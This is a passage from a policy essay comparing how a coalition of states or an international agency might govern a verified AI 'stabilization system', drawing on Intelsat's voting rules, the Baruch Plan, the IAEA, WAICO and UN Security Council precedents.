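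Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could add a material penalty for breaking its promise by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use the chips remotely as long as it kept the promise, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The operator of a stabilization system could run it on those chips, so that misusing the system would put it at risk. But the host would then have a veto over a system that also protected other countries, and an aggressive American government might try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. A joint US-China council would require a similar sacrifice from both countries.

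Timing would also matter. Patell and Guest warn that new safeguards for AI-derived weapons could alert rivals that such weapons were coming. Publishing a certificate for a stabilization system could likewise alert rivals to the system. If the United States published the certificate six months before deploying the system, China would have time to check the proof, but would also know how long it had to stop the deployment.

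## Could a coalition of states run it?

A coalition could give a rival government a vote on the stabilization system, and so less reason to attack. But the designs that could act quickly leave most decisions to one or two governments, and a coalition that consulted everyone might not agree before the danger arrived. No coalition runs such a system, so the evidence comes from a draft treaty, several research notes and essays, and the record of Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a worldwide network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

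### A council of two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI researchers in November 2025, is the most fully drafted text for a coalition of states. Its 15 articles describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agreement was not designed for running verified AI, and as drafted it would probably forbid a stabilization system. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that many. An AI strong enough to find a stabilization system's proofs would probably need far more.

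The coalition's division of authority could carry over to the stabilization system. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, such as tracking AI chips and defining which research is off limits. The Council needs consensus for every new decision, and any Council member can veto any decision the technical body makes.

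The Council appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body, to a four-year term that can be renewed once, and it can recall the Director-General early. Both decisions apparently need consensus, so either government could block an appointment and leave the post empty, or block a recall and keep in office a Director-General whom the other no longer trusted. The article on the Council does not provide for an acting head.

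If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, research and unmonitored groups of chips. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either government can end it by withholding consent. The article does not settle whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

A coalition running the power-grid system could use such a rule, but it would have to decide carefully what happens when the 30 days run out. Suppose the Director-General discovers that the world model is wrong about a common type of transformer, and suspends all repairs that involve it. If the suspension lapses like any other provisional change, one government can restart the repairs while the other still believes they are dangerous.

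Deadlock would also do much less harm under Scher and colleagues' proposal than in a stabilization system. Their ban stays in force if their Council cannot agree, which is the result they want. But attackers can keep using unrepaired security holes while a stabilization system's council is deadlocked over a budget or a new Director-General. The two governments would also pay the whole regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. This would spare poorer countries the cost but let either government slowly shut down the technical body by refusing to agree on its funding.

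Other countries could join and would then keep the use of AI chips under supervision. Any party could complain about another, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the Council could ignore amendments proposed by other members, and could amend the treaty for everyone by consensus among its own members. It could invite some countries to its discussions without giving them a vote.

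Countries that stayed out would have even less protection. They would lose access to AI chips, and any party with credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb their facilities as a last resort. The Council would review such attacks, but the consensus rule applies even when a member is accused of wrongdoing, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own data centres.

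Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes. They would allow more members to join, but only through negotiation. Their Council closely resembles Dalrymple's implementation-adequate coalition, except that it would decide by consensus instead of a weighted vote.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

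The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It chose to form the Intelsat consortium largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organization that works on the transition to advanced AI. Governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and the first satellite launched eight months later.

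Each member's votes depended on how much it expected to use the system. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. The United States could pass any ordinary decision by itself. For 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, supporters needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. On some of these, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the members did not agree within 60 days.

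| Decision | Points needed in 1964 | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A majority of votes cast | The United States |
| Important | 73.5 | The United States, or all the European members together, with 30.5 |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 69.5 | The United States, or all the European members plus Canada, Australia or Japan |

The last threshold was set at exactly the 8.5 points that Canada, Australia and Japan held together, so if all three sided with the United States, Europe could delay a decision for 60 days but not prevent it.

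New members gradually weakened Europe's position. Together they could hold up to 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. The American share could not fall below 50.6%, so the United States kept its veto. But once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could pass an important decision with support from them, Canada, Australia and Japan, even if all of Europe objected. Admitting more countries to a coalition can make its leader stronger by giving it more partners to choose from. Forethought found that the members made most decisions unanimously, so the thresholds probably mattered most as a threat during bargaining.

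A permanent agreement replaced these rules in February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gave every state one vote in an Assembly that considered general policy. A board of governors with votes weighted by use ran the business, and no governor could cast more than 40% of the total. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes those in favor held.

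With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route but not the second. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to stop a decision. A stabilization coalition could copy this rule so that no single government could block its decisions. But an outvoted member of Intelsat stood to lose money and influence, while a government outvoted on a stabilization system might believe its survival was at stake. That government could refuse to carry out the decision if the system ran in its data centres.

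Intelsat also replaced its operator. Comsat, an American company, ran the satellites at first, under policies set by the members. The permanent agreement moved management to Intelsat over a six-year transition that ended in 1979. The 40 grid countries could plan a similar handover from a company to an international staff, though six years would be a long time to depend on a company that had lost the members' confidence.

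### How the states gave Intelsat up

By the 1990s Intelsat faced competition from private satellite companies and undersea fibre-optic cables. Its decision-makers had come to think that intergovernmental decisions were too slow for the market, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company, and SpaceRef's *Historic Assembly Says All Systems Go for 2001* records that all 144 member governments approved the plan.

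The United States had meanwhile set its own terms through the ORBIT Act of March 2000, which tied Intelsat's American licences to conditions such as a board largely independent of its former owners and a public sale of shares. *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act*, a 2004 opinion piece from the trade publication Satellite Today, argued that the law had let one country impose its will on 145 others. That charge is weakened by the fact that Intelsat had decided to privatize before Congress acted. Still, Congress influenced the terms without winning a vote in Intelsat, because it could restrict the company's access to the American market. A voting cap would likewise do little to restrain a country that supplied most of a stabilization system's chips.

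The satellites passed to the new company, Intelsat, in July 2001. The governments kept a small treaty organization, ITSO, which has 149 member countries and monitors whether the company meets its public service obligations. In 2004 Intelsat's board approved a sale to four private investors. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and SES, a satellite company from Luxembourg, bought it in 2025.

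No one planned this sequence in 1964, and it did little harm in a system for telephone calls. But it shows how a public system can pass to private owners through steps that every government accepts. If the 40 grid countries grew tired of slow meetings, they might also sell the operator and keep only the right to monitor it. They would then face the risks of a company sale or bankruptcy after all, and the company's assets would include a list of their security holes.

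### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the satellite model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is tentative and includes a plain-English draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they already share intelligence or the chip industry depends on them. They would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work inside it.

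Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, enough to make ordinary decisions alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that cooperate and sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies, although companies could not vote. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

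Omitting the second condition, as the draft treaty in the appendix does, would remove most of the restraint on the United States. If only the founders had votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 points, or 78%, and could decide to deploy a model without any partner. It would keep that power until all voting countries together held more than 78 points. With the second condition in place, New Zealand would count as much as the United States in that part of the vote. The United States would always need five other founders to approve a deployment, and any four founders could block one.

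In either case, the founders together could still outvote all other countries combined. Even if every share carried a vote, they would hold 67 points, just over two-thirds.

In addition to votes, Forethought proposes safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them.

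Separate shutdown switches and divided weights would suit a research project better than an operator. If each switch works alone, any of nine governments can stop the power-grid system. If each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for political advantage, the chance that at least one does is about 9% a year. Dividing the weights protects a stored model, but the operator must combine them to run it. A host government that controlled the building could then try to copy them.

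Outsiders would get a more generous offer than under the MIRI draft. A country that agreed not to train frontier models and did not attack members could buy AI services cheaply, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits. The founders would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But members would decide by a major vote which countries were "in good standing", and this draft provides no way to appeal. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 1% of the equity from the reserved share.

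China would receive about the same, although it could join and buy more. In Dalrymple's model, a loser must keep 46% of the winner's gains even at the most hopeful settings, and China's share would be far below that. Cheap AI services might be worth far more than the equity, but China would have to trust the founders to keep supplying them.

A broad coalition could also be harder for outsiders to restrain. Other countries might threaten a single leading state with war, or refuse to sell it the machines it needs to make chips. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a consortium would have more military power and fewer potential opponents, and might contain the entire chip supply chain. The eight smaller founders would gain influence inside the coalition, while countries outside it would lose some influence.

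### Democracies and middle powers

Two proposals from 2024 would also begin with democracies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described one, an "entente," in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, slow their adversaries' access to it, and use their lead in AI to gain military superiority. They would then share AI's benefits with any country that supported their strategy, until even their adversaries preferred accepting the same bargain to competing.

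*Chips for Peace*, by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, puts more emphasis on rules. Members of its coalition would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and control chip exports so that outsiders could not undercut the safety rules. Outsiders could accept this coalition more easily than Amodei's, because its members would accept limits on themselves, whereas Amodei's depends on an adversary accepting permanent inferiority. A Chinese government that expected permanent inferiority would have a strong reason to sabotage a stabilization system before the entente could deploy it.

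Middle powers, meaning countries with advanced economies or strategic industries but no leading AI company, could also organize without either superpower. Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed this in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and threaten heavier sanctions against anyone who pursued superintelligence. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. Like the MIRI draft, this plan aims to stop a technology, and its members would not soon have the computing power to run a worldwide system.

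They could build that capacity together, in what Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker. Or they could use their control of essential equipment to demand a place in an American project. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and Japan and Germany supply other critical parts. This leverage may not last if China replaces ASML's technology or the United States builds up its own suppliers.

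| Proposal | First members | Voting rule | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China on the Council | Consensus | No AI chips, and a risk of attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| Forethought | United States and eight allies | Weighted votes, plus two-thirds of founders on major decisions | AI services, trade and some equity, if they cooperate |
| Entente | Democracies | Not specified | Benefits in return for support |
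| Chips for Peace | United States and allies | Not specified | Benefits, with controls on chips for countries that undercut the rules |
| Middle-power agreement | Middle powers, without waiting for the superpowers | Needs a separate design | Trade restrictions, then sanctions |

The middle powers may be better suited to holding a veto than to running the system. Four of them could block deployment under the founders' rule in the Intelsat proposal, without matching American computing power. That would protect them, but Kenya or Brazil would still depend on Canada and Japan sharing their objections.

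### When a government changes or a member leaves

Intelsat coped well with changes of government because a new government could take over its country's seat without gaining control of the satellites. The government in Taiwan, which had joined as the Republic of China, withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined eight months later. In 1978, the new government of a united Vietnam declared that it would keep the country's membership.

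The founders of a democratic coalition would have to decide what to do if a member stopped being democratic. If that member hosted part of the stabilization system, its new government would inherit data centres as well as a seat in the coalition. The European Union can suspend a member's votes for seriously breaching its values, but only after all the other governments agree that the breach exists. The EU began this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and each government promised to protect the other. The EU suspended neither country's votes while those two governments were both in office. If a coalition also required unanimity, two members that had stopped being democratic could block each other's removal.

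A country may also leave a coalition altogether after an election. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under a new president, and left again in January 2026. A climate agreement can survive a member's departure, but the power-grid system might lose half its computers.

Scher and colleagues propose exit rules meant to protect the countries that stay in the agreement. A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and the equipment for making them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, it could still be attacked. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building weapons. Possible reinforcements include kill switches that let each superpower disable the other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries,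 which could seize them.

The same rule would work badly if one of the two founders left. If China withdrew, the United States would be the only remaining member of the Council and could meet the consensus requirement alone. Smaller parties that had joined a treaty run by two rivals would then be in one run by a single superpower, and they would have to give up their chips to leave.

A departing member of the power-grid coalition would have the opposite problem, because it would need continued service. Britain faced a milder version of this after Brexit, when it lost access to the encrypted government signal of Galileo, the EU satellite navigation system that British companies had helped to build. Britain could still use American GPS, but a country that had dismissed its repair teams might have no substitute for the weekly plans. The coalition could promise to keep repairing a former member's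 grid for two or three years, but it would then be sharing sensitive data with a government that no longer followed its rules.

### Speed or consent

Intelsat's two agreements offer a rough comparison of how quickly smaller and larger groups of states can negotiate. The United States decided early to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the governments reached agreement within two years of the American law that began the project. Talks on the permanent agreement opened to a much larger group in February 1969. That agreement gave every country a vote in the Assembly, but it took four years to come into effect. A stabilization system that took as long to negotiate could come too late to prevent an attack.

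The small groups in the current proposals could claim only limited consent. The nine founding countries of an Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's population. A council of the United States and China would cover about a fifth. But China's citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and the two governments might agree with each other and still ignore everyone else. They could, for example, accept blackouts in a small country in order to deploy the system quickly.

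More members would make such a bargain harder to strike, but more people would have a member government to complain to. There would also be more spies, more secrets to protect and more governments able to delay a decision until they got an unrelated favour. Forethought expects an international project to be slower than an American one and possibly worse run, but thinks the added check on any single country outweighs these drawbacks if the project keeps its lead.

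A coalition can have different groups of members make different decisions. In 1999, NATO's 19 governments approved the broad phases of the bombing of Yugoslavia by consensus, while a few governments reviewed the most sensitive targets. French President Jacques Chirac later took credit for sparing bridges in Belgrade. Under this arrangement the alliance could act within days, but Yugoslavs had no say over individual targets, and France had more say than most of its allies.

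For the power grid, all 40 countries could vote occasionally on the limit of 1 in 10,000 and on admitting new members. A council of five could suspend repairs or call in the backup at night. The difficult cases would be urgent decisions that also change the specification, such as relaxing the limit for a week because the system could not otherwise stop an attack. If the council could do this alone, the other 35 countries would not really control the specification, but a vote of all 40 might take too long to prevent a power outage.

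A coalition could also move faster by starting small and adding members later, as Intelsat did. Forethought would require permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States made a similar promise for Intelsat in 1964 because it expected its technical lead to shrink. It still tried to prolong the interim rules, which had no expiry date and lasted three years beyond the target of January 1970. Forethought recognizes that a country leading a successful AGI project might see its advantage grow each year. By the time that country had to renegotiate, the other members might have nothing left to bargain with.

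## Could an international agency run it?

States could write a treaty that let an international agency run a stabilization system, and such an agency would have a better claim than any other candidate to act for the whole world. But no existing agency has this authority, and governments have refused to grant anything like it before. In the closest precedent, the United States proposed in 1946 that an agency own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The rest of the evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations, several proposals for AI agencies, and a treaty that 29 states signed in July 2026.

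### Inspecting a system or owning it

If the 40 countries kept a company as operator of the power-grid system and asked an agency to inspect the company's work, the inspectors would check that it was running the certified software and report any changes. The company would still hold the hardware, the weights and the keys. If the agency owned the system instead, its staff would hold all three and send out the weekly repair plans.

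*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that sorts 47 proposed AI institutions by purpose, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and doing joint research. An agency could do much of this without running a powerful AI system. States would find an inspecting agency easier to accept than one that runs such a system, because they would give up less, but the inspecting agency would depend on them to act on its findings.

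### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the government that inspections alone would not be enough for international control of atomic energy, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds one has to guess what its owner intends. The group proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous plants, including the American ones, and eventually the American bombs.

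The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN that June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that ownership would help because if only an international authority may lawfully run dangerous plants, anyone else who runs one is plainly breaking the rules. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model.

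The authority Baruch proposed would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that threatened world security, and licensed and inspected the rest. It would also have had the sole right to study atomic explosives, since Baruch thought only the best-informed agency could recognize misuse. An agency in charge of a stabilization system would likewise need engineers at least as good as those at the leading companies, which pay far more than the UN does.

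The experts wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. Baruch kept this idea and estimated that a government that seized a plant might still need 12 months to make a bomb. Spreading out data centres would protect an AI system less well, because a government that seized one could copy the weights and soon have a working system of its own.

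Baruch also wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for offences such as building a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five of its permanent members agreed. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the delegates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

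### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet Union had good reason to object to the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The plan began with a survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, arguing that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately.

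An AI agency could face the same problem. Suppose China had to reveal its large data centres in the first year, and the United States had to hand over its best model weights in the third. If the United States withdrew in the second year, it would keep its weights and know where China's data centres were. The two countries could instead exchange things of similar value at each step, but they would have to agree on how much the weights and the data centre locations were worth.

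The Soviet position did soften in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The vote helps explain why Soviet leaders valued their veto, since majority rule would have left them outnumbered on almost every dispute.

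Some of Baruch's American critics thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by war, however the Council voted. Their point also applies to AI. A rule that let an agency penalize the United States or China by majority vote would not give the agency the means to do so.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs and thought the Soviet Union was many years behind, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that even well-run negotiations would probably have failed, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed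 Soviet military secrets. With a checkable certificate, an AI agency would need to see fewer secrets, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has much less authority than Baruch wanted. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counterproposal | IAEA |
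|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The authority | States | States |
| Who punishes violations | Other states, without a veto | Each state, under its own laws | The Security Council, with a veto |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once controls are working | Within three months | No requirement |

A Board of 35 governments supervises the IAEA. Each has one vote, a simple majority decides most questions, and no member has a veto. If inspectors find a violation, the Director-General informs the Board, which can demand a remedy, cut off technical help, and report the violation to the Security Council. The agency cannot impose sanctions or close a plant.

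The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council did not impose sanctions until December, and Iran went on enriching uranium. In June 2025, the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. The inspectors had no say in the attack, and for months afterwards they could not check what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. If inspectors of the power-grid system reported that the operator had altered the software, they too would have to wait for governments to respond, and the operator's own government might be able to block a response.

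The IAEA's statute allows it to acquire facilities and provide services for peaceful nuclear energy. The agency owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a country whose normal supply has failed. A Kazakh company stores the uranium, and the Director-General decides on requests under rules the Board approved in advance.

An agency could own a stabilization system in the same way, with a host country guarding the building, but the uranium reserve is an easier case. Kazakhstan is one of the world's largest uranium producers and has little reason to steal fuel it could buy, whereas a host government might be very tempted to seize the only copy of a system that can disable data centres. Even the uranium reserve was slow to set up. The Board approved it in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in 2019.

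### Proposals for an AI agency

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an agency much like Baruch's authority. Member states would forbid all AI training above about 10²⁴ computing operations except at MAGIC. The agency would work in a highly secure facility without an internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would undergo background checks and promise not to do similar work after leaving.

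MAGIC suits the guaranteed-safe approach unusually well. It would begin with provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and develop stronger models only if that worked. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new research.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how the consortium would vote, how it would choose its head, or what would happen to the models if it broke up. Under a second proposal for MAGIC, *Taking control* (2023), innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. "World leaders" could mean two presidents or 190, and the number would affect whether any innovation was approved.

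MAGIC would also develop systems more than operate them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect member states to deploy the finished systems and share the profits. A facility cut off from the internet could not send weekly repair plans to 40 countries, so another body would have to run a connected copy, and it would need its own rules. Most members would join the ban and share the benefits without seeing the most advanced research, which would leave smaller countries dependent on those that could see it.

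Andrea Miotti returned to the subject in *A Narrow Path* (2024), written with colleagues for the campaign group ControlAI. The plan divides the work among a commission that sets and enforces limits on AI, a joint research laboratory, and a tribunal for disputes. This is a better starting point for a stabilization system, because the people who run the laboratory would not judge complaints about it. But the laboratory would need a new mandate to operate anything worldwide. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, and recommends designing agreements that make doing so politically easier.

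Some company leaders have also called for an international agency, mostly to carry out inspections. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman raised the idea again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that an inspectorate work alongside a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Altman's version the companies would keep their hardware and weights, so the agency could forbid a company to deploy a stabilization system but could not take over running it if the company failed.

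### What exists in late 2026

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 countries include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

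Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examined the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training, coordinating technical standards and matching countries that need AI with those that supply it. They do not include inspecting data centres or running AI systems.

A Council of all the members makes WAICO's decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting. Two-thirds of the members must attend, so with 37 members, 17 votes could be enough to pass a decision. No country has a veto. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin with so few members that it would work like a bilateral arrangement.

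WAICO may earn money from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it can sell services. Its lawyers could perhaps argue that this covers repairing the civilian power grids of members that asked for help, but they could not plausibly extend it to shutting down another country's AI project, especially a military one. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argued for a much stronger WAICO that could monitor compliance and evaluate the most advanced models, with separate voting rules for each of these projects.

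The UN has created two AI bodies of its own. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, first met in July. Magliveras expects neither body to produce binding rules and notes that the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

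At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Global Dialogue gives every nation a seat, but it has no power to approve or stop anything.

An international organization has only the powers its members have given it, expressly or by clear implication. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. The judges held that the legality of these weapons was outside the organization's work, even though they damage health. An agency that took on a stabilization system without a clear mandate would risk a similar ruling.

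| Body | Status in December 2026 | Could it lawfully run a stabilization system? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | At work since 1957 | No, its mandate is nuclear energy |
| WAICO | Agreement signed in July | At most a civilian service for members that request it |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Both at work | No, they assess evidence and hold discussions |
| MAGIC | Proposal | Only if its treaty covered deployment as well as research |
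| Laboratory in *A Narrow Path* | Proposal | Only with a wider mandate |
| New body under the Security Council | Nobody has proposed one formally | Probably, if the Council found a threat to peace |

An agency created by the UN Security Council would be the quickest to set up. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace. It has used this power to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and a UN mission that governed East Timor from 1999 until independence in 2002. It could probably create an operator for a stabilization system with a single resolution, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

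### Five countries with a veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. A Council member must abstain from recommendations for peacefully settling a dispute it is involved in, but it may vote on sanctions or force against itself. The American government could therefore veto any Council penalty for misusing a stabilization system.

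A veto can also end an operation that most members want to continue. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel closed the following month. The United States and its allies had accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons in violation of those sanctions.

The opposite can happen if the original decision has no end date, because the Council needs a new resolution to stop. It imposed broad sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Russia, France and China later wanted to ease or lift them, but the United States and Britain could block this, and most lasted until 2003. A permanent member that benefited from a stabilization system could likewise keep it running against the wishes of the Council's other 14 members. For the 40 grid countries, this might be worse than a veto over the launch, since none of them could stop the system.

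A separate treaty could avoid these problems by using majority voting, as the IAEA's Board does. But governments accept majority rule at the IAEA partly because the Board has little power over them. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over any agency that controlled such a powerful system, and smaller countries would then have to decide whether an agency with two vetoes was better than no agency.

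### Choosing and removing the agency's head

The head of an agency that ran the system would probably have the power to halt it in an emergency, so a vacancy in that post could be dangerous. The UN may soon be without a secretary-general. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on any of the eight candidates to succeed him, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can block.

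Massoud (2026), in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, notes that the UN Charter has no rule for such a deadlock. The Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question* attributes the deadlock less to the candidates than to disagreement among the Security Council's five permanent members about what the job should be. They would surely disagree even more about appointing someone who could switch off a stabilization system.

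In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, and the General Assembly extended his term by three years without the Security Council's recommendation. The Soviet government refused to recognize him as Secretary-General, and he announced his resignation in 1952. If the head of a stabilization agency stayed on in this way, a government could claim that every order to the system was invalid.

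The IAEA has handled succession better. When its Director-General, Yukiya Amano, died in July 2019, the Board appointed an acting head within a week, and a permanent successor took office that December. The Board chooses the Director-General by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

Even if no member has a veto, an agency can be vulnerable to its largest funder. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The United States paid more than a fifth of the organization's budget, and the other members feared that it might stop paying. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. The members of a stabilization agency could protect its head by paying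 several years' contributions in advance, though they would then have less influence over a head who was doing badly.

An agency can also hand over its property in an orderly way when it closes. In April 1946 the members of the League of Nations voted to dissolve it and transferred its buildings and other assets to the new United Nations. They had agreed on a successor, and nobody was rushing to seize the assets.

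### Harm without a remedy

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, near a base for UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Haiti had no recorded cases for at least a century before then. Scientists traced the outbreak to the peacekeepers, whose sewage had leaked into a river. About 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill.

In 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. Under a 1946 convention, national courts cannot hear cases against the UN unless it agrees, but the same convention requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti had promised a claims commission, but nobody set one up. In 2013 the UN rejected the claims without a hearing because they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

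The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not rely on its immunity after failing to provide the alternative. A federal court dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court upheld the decision in August 2016, ruling that the immunity did not depend on whether the UN had met its own obligations. That December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologized and the UN announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims. Governments contributed only a small part of the money.

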